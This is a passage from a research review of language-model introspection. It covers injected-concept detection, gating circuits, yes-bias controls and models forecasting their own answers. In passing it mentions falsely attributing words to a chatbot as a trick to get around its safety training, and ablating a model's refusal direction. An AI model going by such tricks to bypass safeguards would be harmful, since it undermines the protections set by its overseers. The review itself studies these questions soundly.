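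The result also depended on post-training and on the prompt. Some versions of Claude with post-training designed to avoid refusals often claimed to detect an injected concept when there was none. The base models did too, and none of them correctly detected injections at a higher rate than it raised false alarms. When Lindsey asked Opus 4.1 whether it was experiencing anything unusual, without explaining injection, 2 of 50 replies suggested that it had noticed the concept.

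Another of Lindsey's experiments is closer to a task a chatbot might face. The model was asked what word came to mind when it read a sentence, but the experimenter filled in an unrelated word, such as "bread", as its answer. When asked whether it had meant to say that, the model usually called it an accident. If the experimenter had injected the activation pattern for "bread" while the model read the sentence, the model more often accepted the word as intended. Injecting the pattern after the answer had no such effect. The model therefore seems to compare the word with its earlier activations, rather than judging only by whether the word fits the text. Injection worked best at a different layer than in the previous experiment, just past the middle of the model, so the two abilities probably rely on different mechanisms.

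### A bias towards "yes"

To check whether injections made Opus 4.1 more likely to say "yes" to any question, Lindsey asked it unrelated questions to which the answer was no. The injections didn't make it answer "yes" more often.

A smaller model fails the same check. In *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)*, Hahami, Sinha and Jain (2026) tested Llama-3.1-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, at 40 combinations of layer and injection strength. They measured how much an injection raised the log-odds of "Yes" over "No" for both the detection question and questions such as whether people can breathe underwater without equipment. The two increases were nearly identical in every case, with an average difference of −0.006, so the model's answers gave no evidence that it detected the injection.

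Injections can bias much larger models towards saying yes in ways that obvious questions don't reveal. Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, repeated the experiment with Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B. Injections rarely made these models say yes to plainly false questions. But at many layers, the models were as likely to say that another model had received an injection as that they had. Even at a setting where this didn't happen, Qwen claimed 29 per cent of the time to feel as though it had hands, and 16 per cent of its coherent replies agreed that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. It reported injected thoughts of its own more often than it made either of these claims, so it does detect some injections, but bias accounts for part of the raw rate.

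Researchers can avoid the problem by asking a question that isn't yes-or-no. In sentence localisation, they give the model several numbered sentences, inject a pattern into its activations for one of them, and ask which one it was. A general push towards "yes" doesn't help the model pick the right sentence. Hahami and colleagues tested the same Llama model with five sentences, where guessing gives 20 per cent accuracy, and it reached about 88 per cent at the best layer and injection strength. In a version with ten sentences, where guessing gives 10 per cent, it averaged only 17 per cent across all the settings.

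Accuracy on this task is highest in early layers. In *Detecting the Disturbance* (2025), an earlier study that used ten sentences, accuracy reached 88 per cent but fell to chance beyond layer 8. Claude's detections peaked two-thirds of the way through the network, so the two tasks may not measure the same ability.

In localisation tests, the model also knows that an injection has taken place, so it never has to detect one. Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *A mechanistic study of language model introspection*, added the answer "none" to a choice of ten positions. Three models with 4 to 12 billion parameters found the right position in 44 to 66 per cent of trials on average, although the team had kept only the concepts that each model located best. The models correctly answered "none" in 63 to 89 per cent of trials without an injection. They can therefore detect and locate an injection without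 help from a bias towards "yes", but with many more false alarms than Claude.

### A circuit that switches off a default "No"

In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, Macar, Yang and colleagues traced how Gemma 3, a 27-billion-parameter model with 62 layers, detects patterns injected into its activations. They injected patterns for 500 concepts at layer 37. The model reported an injection in 38 per cent of these trials on average, and never reported one when there was none. The detection rate varied by concept, from 100 per cent for garlic to zero for silk.

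The team broke the later layers' computation into features and found two kinds that affect the model's answer. "Gate" features, mostly in layers 45 to 61, promote the answer "No" and are most active when there is no injection. Hundreds of thousands of "evidence carriers", concentrated just after the injected layer, each become more active as the activations move in a particular direction. Some relate to the injected concept, such as features for geological terms when the concept is granite, while others respond to interjections and similar turns in informal text. Evidence carriers suppress the gates, which removes their support for "No", allowing the model to answer "Yes".

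A simplified version shows why this takes two steps. Let x be the size of a disturbance along one direction, where x can be negative. One carrier outputs x if it is positive and otherwise zero, and another outputs −x if that is positive and otherwise zero. Their sum is |x|. A gate that starts at 3 and subtracts this sum has the activation

g = max(0, 3 − |x|)

The gate is 3 when there is no disturbance, 1 when x is 2 or −2, and 0 when x is beyond 3 in either direction. A single unit that took a weighted sum of the original activations couldn't respond the same way to opposite disturbances.

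Macar and colleagues tested whether the gates matter by leaving the injection in place but resetting the 200 strongest gates to the values they have without one. Detection fell from 39.5 to 10.1 per cent. When they copied the gates' values from injected runs into runs without an injection, the model claimed a detection up to 25.1 per cent of the time. The features that most strongly promoted "Yes" made no difference.

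These results also count against a simple bias towards "yes". Among 1,000 pairs of easily detected concepts, with patterns a and b, the model reported a detection for both a − b and b − a in 23.3 per cent of cases. If it reported a detection only when the injected pattern pointed far enough along some fixed "yes" direction u, it could detect at most one of the two differences, because u·(b − a) = −u·(a − b).

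Zou and colleagues also found a two-part mechanism by studying attention heads. A group of 32 heads in the middle layers affects whether a model reports an injection, and one or two heads in a later layer help select the position it names. When the team redirected the later heads towards a different position, that position became the most common answer. Resetting the middle group suppressed reports even when the later heads still carried the location.

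In Gemma, by contrast, no single attention head had much effect on detection. The tasks may explain the difference. To locate an injection, a model has to move information from an earlier position to the one where it answers. In the detection task, the injection continues throughout the reply, so the activations are already disturbed when the model answers.

### Why training would build this circuit

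Ordinary training examples don't involve injections, so the circuit must have developed for some other reason. Most of the evidence on when it appears comes from comparing stages of training. Gemma's base model reported detecting an injection about as often when there was one (about 40 per cent of trials) as when there wasn't (42 per cent). The main gate feature responded to injections much more weakly in the base model than in the finished model.

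OLMo, an open model, has public versions from every stage of training. Macar and colleagues found that it could tell injected trials from ordinary ones only after direct preference optimisation, or DPO. This stage uses pairs of answers to the same prompt and makes the preferred answer more likely relative to the other. The team then took the version from just before this stage and trained it further in different ways:

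| Further training | Detection rate minus false-alarm rate (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| None | −11.5 |
| Preference pairs, with DPO | +14.4 |
| Preference pairs, with another contrastive method | +14.3 |
| Preference pairs with the labels shuffled | +0.6 |
| Preference pairs with the labels reversed | −21.8 |
| Preferred answers only | −13.5 |

The contrast between better and worse answers matters much more than their subject, since pairs about mathematics alone or in other languages alone also worked. But the contrast can't be the whole explanation for Gemma, where DPO on the base model gave a difference of at most 4.6 points, compared with 38.2 for the finished model. Macar and colleagues acknowledge that they did not find out how post-training produces the circuit.

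An injection might set off a mechanism for noticing mismatches that developed because it helps with other tasks. Lindsey points out that predicting text is easier for a model that keeps track of how likely the text so far has been. A chatbot also benefits from recognising words that a user has falsely attributed to it, a common trick for getting around its safety training. The evidence carriers that respond to interjections fit this idea, since interjections often mark something unexpected.

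A model may also be sensitive to disturbances well before post-training. In *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026) asked versions of OLMo 3 from throughout pretraining which of nine sentences had been disturbed. The finished base model answered correctly 89.6 per cent of the time. Early in pretraining, after 8.4 billion tokens, the model's answers were no better than guessing, but a linear probe could already find the sentence 98.3 per cent of the time. Even in a model with random weights, the probe was right 37 per cent of the time, compared with 11 per cent for guessing. The trace of a disturbance thus comes partly from the architecture, and the model learns to report it later. These figures are for injections at the first layer. For injections at layer 6, the base model's accuracy was only 37.7 per cent.

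These findings suggest that pretraining provides the sensitivity and preference training provides the default "No". A base model says yes about 40 per cent of the time with or without a disturbance, so it has no stable answer for a disturbance to overturn. Preference training could supply one by penalising unsupported claims on any subject, which would explain why the labels matter more than the topic. But it would not explain why a disturbance overturns this "No" and not the "No" to a question about breathing underwater. One test would be to check whether the evidence carriers already respond to injections in the base model.

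Post-training also seems to hide some of a model's ability to notice changes to its activations. When Macar and colleagues removed the direction in Gemma's activations that controls refusals, the detection rate for weaker injections rose from 10.8 to 63.8 per cent, and the false alarm rate rose from zero to 7.3 per cent. Training the model to deny having thoughts may therefore also make it deny injected thoughts.

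### A signal that fades before the output

A model can also contain evidence of an injection that its answer doesn't reflect. In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) injected concepts into Qwen2.5-Coder-32B while it processed the first part of a conversation, then removed the injection before asking about it. The model could therefore rely only on what the earlier activations had preserved. The earlier text was fixed in advance, so the model couldn't find clues in its own writing.

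By default, the probability of "yes" was 0.3 per cent after an injection and 0.2 per cent without one. The team then added a document to the prompt that explained how a transformer can use its earlier activations, and included the abstract of Lindsey's paper. The probability rose to 39.9 per cent after an injection and 0.8 per cent without one. A greater willingness to say yes can't easily account for this, because an injection multiplied the odds of "yes" by about 80 with the document, compared with about 1.5 without it.

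To see where the signal was, Pearson-Vogel and colleagues applied the model's final step, which turns activations into word probabilities, to earlier layers. In this 64-layer model, the effect of the injection appeared around layer 48 and peaked around layers 58 to 62, where the probability of "yes" came close to 100 per cent. The effect then dropped sharply in the last two or three layers. Lederman and Mahowald found a similar pattern in their larger models, even in trials where the model answered no. But the last layers are part of how the model works out its answer, so a reading from layer 60 isn't a finished answer that they hide. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues considered post-training, pretraining and the strangeness of the question as possible reasons for the drop, but tested none of them.

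The document doesn't have the same effect in all models. In Llama-3.3-70B, the document lowered accuracy from 75 to 38 per cent, where guessing gives 50. In Qwen, asking the vaguer question of whether some concept seemed particularly salient worked better than describing the injection correctly, and it worked best when the prompt also contained meaningless filler text. However, the model may not need to detect the injection to answer the vague question, because a concept that is still active could directly make it answer yes.

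Injections hardly changed the answers to easy factual control questions, but they raised the probability of "yes" by up to 25.8 percentage points on control questions that the model often gets wrong, such as whether snakes have eyelids. In several conditions, this change was larger than the one on the detection question. Some of the effect on the detection question may therefore come from injections changing uncertain answers in general.

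### Noticing without naming

Lederman and Mahowald argue that models detect an injection without access to the injected concept, and then guess what it was. When Qwen3-235B reported an injection but named the wrong concept, it said "apple" 74.8 per cent of the time. "Apple" was also Llama's most common wrong guess, at 21.3 per cent. If the mechanism that detected the injection also identified the concept, we'd expect wrong guesses to resemble that concept.

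These guesses are weaker evidence than they seem. The automatic grader had instructions to be very lenient about what counted as the right concept, so it may have marked near misses as correct. The wrong answers would then be mostly unrelated words.

The team's other experiments don't have this weakness. In one, the researchers had the model say the concept word early in the conversation, where it would normally say "Ok". This improved naming by up to 17.7 percentage points and detection by up to 11.4, and naming improved more than detection at every layer. In another, they stopped the injection just before the reply. Detection hardly changed, but with injections in the later layers the model mentioned the concept much less often. Correct names also came later in the reply than wrong ones. With injections at layer 35, correct names came after about 43 words and wrong ones after about 12.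 This suggests that the model often names the concept correctly because the continuing injection pushes its writing towards that concept.

The results from Pearson-Vogel and colleagues seem to support the opposite conclusion. They asked Qwen to choose the injected concept from a shuffled list of nine, again after removing the injection. Perfect identification would provide log₂ 9 = 3.17 bits. Readings from the model's later layers provided 1.05 bits with the document and up to 1.66 with another prompt. Under that prompt, the readings were nearly always right about programming and never right about cats or bread. Lederman and Mahowald reply that an injected concept can have lasting effects without the model recognising it as injected. A model might choose "programming" just because that concept is still active, and Pearson-Vogel and colleagues accept this limit.

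The injected concept does affect whether a model notices the injection, as the difference between garlic and silk shows. But it can do so without the model being able to report which concept it was, just as a smoke alarm may be more sensitive to some kinds of smoke without indicating which kind set it off. Macar and colleagues likewise found that detecting an injection and naming the concept depend on largely separate mechanisms.

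### Injections and other anomalies

Even if a model's reports of injections are not due to bias, the model may be detecting unusual states in general. The usual experiment can't rule this out, because the model's state is unusual only in trials with an injection. Singh and colleagues added trials with no injection but a strange prompt, which told the model that it was obsessed with a certain concept and that everything it wanted to say related to that concept. Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen3-32B, which had passed the ordinary test, often classified these trials as injections.

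That mistake is understandable when the only other option is that nothing happened, but the models also failed when they could choose between "injection", "manipulated prompt" and "neither". Llama was close to chance and mostly chose "injection", while Qwen mostly chose "neither". Singh and colleagues conclude that the models may be detecting irregularity in general. In another apparent success, models had learned from examples to predict labels that researchers derived from the models' own activations. The same team showed that simple classifiers that saw only the input words did just as well, so the task didn't require access to activations.

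Zou and colleagues count a report as introspective if it depends on an internal change and isn't just a direct translation of that change into words, so they don't regard anomaly detection as an alternative to introspection. For Singh and colleagues, a model must represent its own representations to count as monitoring its state. They give the example of a program that prints "my activations were altered" whenever a number gets too large, which could be very accurate without meeting this requirement.

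The two sides agree on more than their titles suggest. The experiments on localisation and on Gemma's gates show that a disturbance can affect a model's report through its internal processing, not only by making the model more likely to answer "yes" to any question. The critics have shown that such reports often give no reliable information about what the disturbance was or whether an injection caused it.

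Gemma's gates qualify as a small self-model because they affect the answer and indicate whether the current activations are unusual. Measuring them on Singh and colleagues' strange prompts would be useful. If the gates fell just as far, they would indicate anything unexpected, including unusual text.

### From disturbances to behaviour

To detect a disturbance, a model needs a standard for what its activations should be like in the current context and a way to respond when they differ. It doesn't need information about how it usually behaves. It does need such information to predict that it will give in to a user's pushback, since that is an ordinary tendency and involves no anomaly. Lindsey suggests keeping "introspection" for access to internal states and using "self-modelling" or "self-knowledge" for predictions of behaviour.

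Steering vectors have made models both take risks and call themselves risk-seeking. Researchers could test how closely this kind of self-description is related to anomaly detection by asking the steered models whether they detect an injected thought. If the models described their risk-taking accurately but noticed no injection, the description wouldn't depend on anomaly detection.

An injection can also change a model's behaviour without the model reporting it. In one of Lindsey's trials with the pattern for "ocean", the model denied detecting a thought and then added that the ocean remained calm. Even a model that correctly detects an injection may not know how it will act next. Researchers could test this by injecting a pattern that makes a model take more risks, asking it to forecast its choices, and then letting it choose with the pattern still in place. If its forecasts changed along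 with its choices, and were more accurate when it had noticed the injection, then noticing would help it predict its behaviour.

Detecting an injection is also an easier test of privileged access than forecasting one's own behaviour. An observer who reads the same prompt can't tell whether there was an injection, so a model that detects injections reliably does better than that observer. A model that forecasts its own behaviour has to do better than other models, which can learn from records of that behaviour.

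## Predicting one's own answer to a single prompt

A language model could predict its own answer to an ordinary prompt by working out the answer internally, which researchers call self-simulation. Suppose we ask a model, "If someone asked you to name a number from 1 to 100, would your number be odd or even?" The model could work out which number it would give, say 42, check that 42 is even, and reply "even" without writing the number. It needs no stored description of its habits to do this, because it makes the prediction with the same weights that would produce the answer.

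In *Looking Inward*, Binder and colleagues proposed self-simulation to explain how models they had trained could predict their own answers. In their example, a model asked for the second character of its response to "Near the summits of Mount" computes "Fuji" in one layer and extracts the "u" in a later one. They always asked about a property of the answer, such as one of its letters, because a model asked for the whole answer could ignore the question and respond to the prompt inside it. The models had to reply without writing out any reasoning.

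The team didn't look inside the models, so self-simulation remains a hypothesis. One could test it by finding the activations that represent "Fuji" and replacing them with those for "Everest". A self-simulating model should then answer "v", the second letter of "Everest".

### Forecasts before and after training

Without training, models are poor at predicting their own answers. Binder and colleagues found that their forecasts were about as accurate as always guessing the most common answer to that type of question. They then fine-tuned each model on 30,000 examples of its own behaviour from six datasets and tested it on six others. GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 32.6 to 49.4 per cent. The test prompts were new, but the models predicted the same properties of their answers as in training.

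To check for privileged access, the team trained a second model on the same examples of the first model's behaviour. Llama 3.1, with 70 billion parameters, predicted its own answers with 48.5 per cent accuracy, while GPT-4o, a more capable model, predicted Llama's with 31.8 per cent. GPT-4o predicted its own answers with 49.4 per cent accuracy and Llama predicted GPT-4o's with 36.6 per cent, so the gap can't just reflect one model's greater ability. GPT-4o didn't simply need more data either, since its accuracy on Llama stopped improving after about 10,000 examples. The older GPT-3.5 had an advantage of less than one percentage point in predicting itself.

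Training a model to predict itself might also make its behaviour simpler and therefore easier to predict, just as Premakumar and colleagues' classifiers became simpler. Binder's team tested for this by choosing prompts on which the model's answers were about as varied after training as before, and the results held.

The forecasts also contained information that the training examples lacked. Suppose a model asked for an animal says "cat" 60 per cent of the time, "bear" 30 per cent and "bat" 10 per cent. The second letter is then "a" 70 per cent of the time. The training examples used only the most likely answer and so left out such proportions, yet Llama's forecasts came to match them fairly well. On one such task, the average error fell from 23.0 to 8.7 percentage points, compared with 21.3 when another model made the forecasts.

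If a model forecasts its answers by simulating itself, its forecasts should change when the model changes. The team took the GPT-4o that had learned to forecast itself and fine-tuned it on 1,000 ordinary answers by Claude 3.5 Sonnet, none of which contained a forecast. This also changed its answers to other prompts. Where its answers had changed, its forecasts matched the new answers 35.4 per cent of the time and the old ones 21.7 per cent. A model that had only memorised facts about itself would have kept forecasting the old answers. However, the new answers may have been more typical and so easier to guess, which would raise the first figure even without self-simulation.

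Self-simulation would also explain where the forecasts fail. A transformer computes the first word of its answer in one pass through its layers, but the rest depends on words it hasn't written yet. The trained models did no better than guessing the most common answer at forecasting the main character's name in a story they would write, the sentiment of a film review or the length of a response. Models can prepare some later words in advance, but apparently not enough to make these forecasts. The training also didn't consistently improve results on broader tests of self-knowledge or on tasks that required a model to coordinate with copies of itself.

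### Do similar models do just as well?

A model can also forecast another model's answers by simulating itself. If it would answer 38, it correctly forecasts "even" for a model that would answer 42. Its accuracy on the other model is the share of prompts on which their answers agree on the property being forecast. If that share is 80 per cent, a model that simulates itself perfectly can predict its own answers only 20 points better than the other model can. The advantage therefore depends on how much the two models differ.

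Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025) raised this dependence as an objection in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*. A model could predict itself better than it predicts another model because the two learned from different data or find different things easy to learn, rather than because it has access to its own states. A convincing test has to compare a model with others that are almost the same.

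They tested 21 open models, with 1.5 to 405 billion parameters, without fine-tuning them. For each pair of sentences, one grammatical and one not, they compared the probabilities that a model assigned to the two sentences and also asked it which was better English. They then correlated each model's answers with its own probabilities and with every other model's.

The correlations never exceeded 0.25. A model's answers matched its own probabilities no better than they matched those of a model from the same family, and only slightly better (by 0.03) than those of an unrelated model. Song and colleagues got a similar result when the models chose between two possible next words, a task closer to what a model could simulate in one pass.

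They also controlled statistically for how similar each pair of models was, expecting a model with privileged access to do better on itself than this similarity implied. That test may be too strict. Suppose a model's verbal answers are a noisy copy of its own probabilities and correlate with them at r. If the noise has nothing to do with the other model, the answers will correlate with the other model's probabilities at

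r × s

where s is the correlation between the two models' probabilities. When a model is compared with itself, s is 1 and the result is r, which lies on the same straight line as all the other comparisons. Controlling for similarity would therefore leave no extra advantage, even though the answers came from the model's own probabilities.

The noisy-copy account doesn't fit these models' results, though. A noisy copy should produce no difference between a model paired with itself and a pair of less similar models, but with the control in place, the less similar pairs did slightly better. The verbal answers probably rely mostly on knowledge of grammar that all the models share.

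Neither Binder's team nor Song's team found that models forecast their own answers well without being trained to, but the teams disagree about what that training achieved. Song and colleagues point out that Binder's team did not control for similarity between the models beyond giving both the same examples. The experiment with the altered GPT-4o partly answers this objection, because the altered model was very similar to the original, yet its forecasts still matched its own answers better than the original's answers. A fuller test would train both versions on the same examples and have each forecast the other's answers.

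If models do simulate themselves, similarity isn't really a rival explanation. A model that forecasts its answer by running its own weights is accurate because those weights also produce the answer, and another model with nearly the same weights would be nearly as accurate. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* takes a similar position. Lindsey accepts that models are better at modelling themselves than at modelling others, and attributes this to a model's access to the abstractions it has learned. But he doesn't think the results show any explicit awareness of how the model processes information.

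### What counts as privileged

Part of the dispute is about what advantage a model must have over an outsider for its access to count as privileged. Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025), in *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, propose a strict standard, under which a model introspects only if its way of getting information about its internal states is more reliable than any method a third party could use with the same amount of computation or less.

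They argue against Comsa and Shanahan's standard, which requires only that the internal state cause the accurate report. If an experimenter takes a feverish person's temperature while they sleep and shows them the thermometer when they wake up, the person can correctly report the fever, and the fever caused the report. But anyone else could have read the same thermometer.

The disputed case concerns temperature, the setting that controls how randomly a language model picks each word. Comsa and Shanahan described a model that wrote a sentence about elephants and then correctly judged whether its temperature was high or low. Song and colleagues varied both the temperature and the request, asking four GPT and Gemini models for factual, neutral or crazy sentences about elephants, unicorns or murlocs (creatures from a video game). Whatever the real setting, the models nearly always reported a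 high temperature after a crazy sentence and a low one after a factual sentence. They judged their own temperature no more accurately than that of another model whose sentence they had read, and neither judgment was better than chance.

This shows how a report can look introspective without being so, but temperature is unusually hard for a model to detect. The software applies the setting after the network has computed its scores for the possible next words, so the network can detect it only through the words that result. Failing to detect temperature is therefore little evidence about whether a model can report states that the network does compute.

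Whether self-simulation counts as privileged access under the strict standard depends on what the outsider can do. An outsider who can run Llama on a prompt gets its actual answer, using no more computation than Llama needs to predict it, so Llama's access isn't privileged relative to that outsider. It is privileged relative to an outsider who has only records of Llama's past answers. Binder's team had this second kind of outsider in mind, and Song and colleagues accept the team's result as evidence of privileged access in larger models after fine-tuning.

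Singh and colleagues also accept that self-simulation provides privileged access, but they don't count it as introspection in their stronger sense, which requires a model to represent its own representations. A model that labels a film review favourable also reads its answer off its internal states, and nobody calls that introspection. Computing 42 internally and then reporting "even" may be no different. Self-simulation is still useful, because the forecast depends on the computed answer, which carries information about what the model would do. But it is a self-model only in a weak sense, since the model has to compute the answer afresh for every prompt.

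### Forecasts without special training

Naphade, Bhargav and colleagues (2026), in *Me, Myself, and π*, tested whether models can forecast themselves without training for it. The π in the title is the usual symbol for a policy, the rule by which an agent chooses its actions, which for a language model are its next words. Their benchmark has 796 items in four tasks, and the scores below are for ten models:

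| Task | What the model has to do | Range of scores |
|---|---|---|
| Later word | Name a particular word of the answer it would give | 38–60% |
| Ethical dilemma | Forecast, without reasoning, how likely it would be to choose each option after reasoning | 54–70% |
| Prompt recognition | Pick out which of several similar prompts led it to write a text | 36–61% |
| Clues | Write ten clues from which a fresh copy of itself can guess a word | 91–99% |

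On average, models predicted their own answers better than other models did (p = 0.021). This test is weaker than the one in *Looking Inward*, where both models learned from the same examples, because here the other models had no examples of the target's behaviour. If every model simulated itself, even when predicting another model, the differences between their answers would be enough to produce this result.

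For the dilemmas, the team tested whether a model's forecast or its immediate choice, made without reasoning, was closer to the choice it made after reasoning. GPT-5.2's forecasts were much closer. But the measure they used, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, heavily penalises misplaced confidence. If a model chooses option A in 60 per cent of cases after reasoning, an immediate estimate of 95 per cent has a divergence of 0.56, while a forecast of 50 per cent has one of only 0.02. A model could therefore score well just by hedging its forecasts.

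Naphade and colleagues looked for a mechanism in Qwen3-32B. Forecasts and immediate choices began to differ at layer 60, where the model spread its attention more widely over the text when forecasting. Copying this attention pattern into the immediate run reproduced 23.9 per cent of the difference. They call the spreading "attention diffusion" and suggest that it leads to a more careful reading of the dilemma. However, the request for a forecast was also longer than the one for a choice, so attention had more words to spread over.

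Their most interesting experiment tested how self-prediction could arise from ordinary training. They fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on 500 questions, teaching it to use randomly assigned words as the first or second word of its answers. The training included no questions about the model's own answers. Afterwards, the model was better at predicting its first or second word when asked. General knowledge can't explain this because the words were assigned randomly. If the finding holds up, self-prediction can emerge simply because learning to give an answer also teaches a model to predict it.

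A less interesting explanation is that the model learned to produce the assigned word whenever it saw the question, no matter what else the prompt asked. The team also restricted the model's replies to the 50 words in use. One could test this explanation by asking what another model's first word would be, or whether the assigned word contains an "e", because a model that just repeats the word would get both wrong.

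### Would an edited prompt change the answer?

Forecasting a number or a letter has little practical use, since anyone can run the model and look. It would be more useful if a model could tell us what its answer depends on. Zeng, Assis and Wang (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling*, collected nine kinds of question about a model's behaviour, most of which concern the effects of changing a prompt:

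| Task | Question to the model |
|---|---|
| Flip decision | Would this edit change your answer? |
| Flip rate | How likely is this edit to change your output? |
| Perturbation choice | Which of three edits is most likely to change your answer? |
| Component attribution | Which part of the prompt affects your output most if we remove it? |
| Edit proposal | Can you write an edit that would change your answer? |
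| Output prediction | What would you write in full? |
| Feature rate | How likely is a particular feature to appear in your output? |
| Self-accuracy | How likely are you to answer correctly? |
| Confidence recall | How confident were you in your answer? |

The prompts come from tests of mathematics, coding, safety and social bias. The correct label depends on what the model does when the researchers run it several times, so each model faces a different test. If edits change a model's answer only 5 per cent of the time, it can score 0.95 by always saying "no". Zeng and colleagues therefore subtract the score of a dummy predictor, which sees only how the model behaves overall and makes the same forecast for every example:

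skill = model's score − dummy's score

The model that always answers "no" has a skill of zero. A model whose answers change half the time, and which predicts 60 per cent of the changes correctly, has a skill of 0.10 despite its much lower score. The 18 models tested had some skill, but far from the maximum, and more capable models weren't consistently better. On flip decisions, some small and mid-sized models had more skill than several of the strongest.

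Even frontier models of early 2026 failed to predict how simple edits to a prompt would affect their answers. In one example, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro both correctly answered 623 to a school maths problem. With a short misleading statement added to the prompt, GPT-5.5 answered 622 in nine of ten runs and Gemini in all ten. Both models predicted that the edit wouldn't change their answer. A possible reason is that the prediction question drew attention to the edit. A model asked about a misleading statement may identify it as misleading, and then wrongly predict that it would also do so if the statement appeared in a prompt without warning.

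Claude Opus 4.7 made a different kind of mistake by predicting how programmers usually solve a problem instead of how it would solve it. When asked how likely it was to use certain built-in functions in a short program, it said 92 per cent, reasoning that one of them was the standard way to write such code. It had used them in one of five runs. Five runs are too few to measure a rate precisely, so some of the errors in the benchmark will come from the labels rather than the models.

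Zeng and colleagues then used reinforcement learning to train three open models, rewarding each for forecasts that matched its measured behaviour. An automatic pipeline proposed edits to prompts from about 100 datasets, ran the model to see what each edit did, and kept the edits that had either a clear effect or no effect. Training on a mixture of tasks raised the overall skill of all three models, and training on one task often helped with others. Gains from imitating correct forecasts, the method used in most earlier work, did not transfer reliably to other tasks. Training on a harder version of the task, based on long conversations in which the model acts as an agent, improved two of the models on the original benchmark but made the third worse.

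These gains don't seem to come from privileged access. When trained models forecast each other's behaviour, Qwen could beat Llama at forecasting Llama. Models did have an advantage in forecasting themselves in one comparison, between Qwen3-8B and GPT-OSS-20B, but not consistently. Success depended at least as much on the forecaster's capability as on whose behaviour it was forecasting.

Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) reached the same conclusion in *Would this change your answer?*, using behaviour they hadn't planned in advance. Their system searches a model's replies to real users for anything unexpected and edits the prompt to find the cause. In 26 of 30 replies, for example, Gemma 3 misstated which numbers a function called randomNum could return. Renaming the function's inputs from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b" cut this to 1 in 30, so the names had caused the mistake.

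Karvonen and colleagues trained models to predict whether such edits would change their behaviour. The models improved on new cases, on prompts from a new source, and on a separate test in which someone hints at an answer. They roughly matched Claude Opus 4.8, which had read the same transcripts but was not trained on them. Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B did as well when trained on examples of each other's behaviour as when trained on examples of their own, so the team found no evidence of privileged access.

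*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) offers evidence on the other side, though it tests explanations instead of forecasts. A model explains its behaviour, and a separate model then uses the explanation to predict what the first would do in related cases. Models' explanations of their own behaviour helped the predictor more than explanations from other models did, even when the other models were stronger. Part of the advantage may come from a model's access to its own written reasoning, but the Gemma 3 models, which don't produce such reasoning, showed the advantage too. However, the other explainers all came from different model families, so Song and colleagues' objection applies here as well. A model from the same family might have explained the behaviour just as well.

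### Training on internal facts

A model's answer is only the end product of its computation, and anyone can observe it. Some researchers have therefore trained models to report facts about the computation itself. Plunkett and colleagues, for example, trained random preferences for fictional characters into models, and trained the models to report some characters' preferences correctly. This improved their reports for other characters, and also for preferences that the team hadn't trained in. For 100 new characters, such as Jean Valjean choosing a cereal, the correlation between the weights a model reported and those it used rose from 0.46 to 0.71 in GPT-4o and from 0.40 to 0.70 in GPT-4o mini.

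The best comparable figure for people reporting their own preferences is about 0.80. But a model's untrained ideas about Jean Valjean are partly common sense, which other models share, and the experiment didn't have a second model guess the same weights. It therefore can't show how much of the improvement depends on access to the model's own states. Plunkett and colleagues take no position on whether their models introspect.

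Li, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, tested whether a model explains itself better than other models explain it. They used standard interpretability methods to find the correct answers to three kinds of question about a model, then trained several models to give those answers.

The first question is what a feature inside the model responds to. A feature that is active on "Tokyo", "NYC" and "Paris" might stand for city names. The researchers feed the feature's direction into the explaining model as though it were a word, and the model has to describe it. If the two models have activations of different sizes, a simple trained map translates between them. For features of Llama-3.1-8B, the results were:

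| Explaining model | Similarity to reference description (maximum 100) | Score on whole activations (maximum 100) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 76.2 | 49.7 |
| Llama-3-8B | 77.0 | 49.3 |
| Qwen3-8B | 70.3 | 21.1 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, map started at random | 63.9 | 12.6 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, map trained in advance to align activations | 74.1 | 33.8 |

The last column shows results from a harder test, in which the models had to describe a complete pattern of activation after training only on single features. A model needed far fewer examples to learn about its own features. With 0.8 per cent of the training data, Llama-3.1-8B reached 71 per cent of its final score on the first measure, compared with 35 per cent for Qwen.

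Li and colleagues describe this as privileged access, but Llama-3-8B, an earlier model, explained Llama-3.1-8B as well as that model explained itself. The 70-billion-parameter model also did much better after the team aligned its activations with the target's. Success seems to depend on having similar activations, as Song and colleagues' objection would predict. The researchers also give the explaining model the feature, so it doesn't have to find the feature within itself. It only has to interpret a pattern that already has roughly the right meaning in its own activations, while other models first have to learn a translation.

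The second question is whether replacing part of the model's activations changes its answer, and to what. For example, the model continues "Paris is the capital of" with "France". The researchers then insert an activation recorded from "Rome is the capital of", and the explaining model has to predict the result. After training, Qwen3-8B got both parts right for itself in 64.0 per cent of cases, compared with 54.1 per cent for Llama-3.1-8B predicting Qwen. Without training, Qwen got both right in 5.0 per cent.

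For the third question, which returns to behaviour, Li's team adds a hint such as "Hint: B" to a multiple-choice question and asks how the model's answer would change without it. Qwen was right about itself in 83.4 per cent of cases, while Llama was right about Qwen in 58.1 per cent. This conflicts with two other results. In *Looking Inward*, Llama forecast whether it would give in to hints or challenges such as "Are you sure?" with 74.5 per cent accuracy, and GPT-4o forecast Llama's behaviour with 76.5 per cent. Karvonen and colleagues found no advantage for self-prediction using the same Qwen model and the chat version of Llama-3.1-8B, where Li's team had used the base version.

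Self-simulation may explain the difference. Qwen's answer without a hint is a single letter, which it can compute in one pass. A model predicting whether it would give in when challenged has to simulate an answer, a challenge and a second answer. Karvonen's questions are about how often something would happen across many long replies. If this explanation is right, models should have an advantage in predicting themselves when the behaviour is one short step from the prompt, and lose it as the number of steps grows. Nobody seems to have varied the number of steps while keeping the models and the type of question the same.

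*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, likewise concludes that privileged access is possible on some tasks under favourable conditions, but isn't universal or reliable. It also cautions that a solver with no access to a model's internals can pass some standard tests of putting activations into words.

### Networks that experiment on themselves

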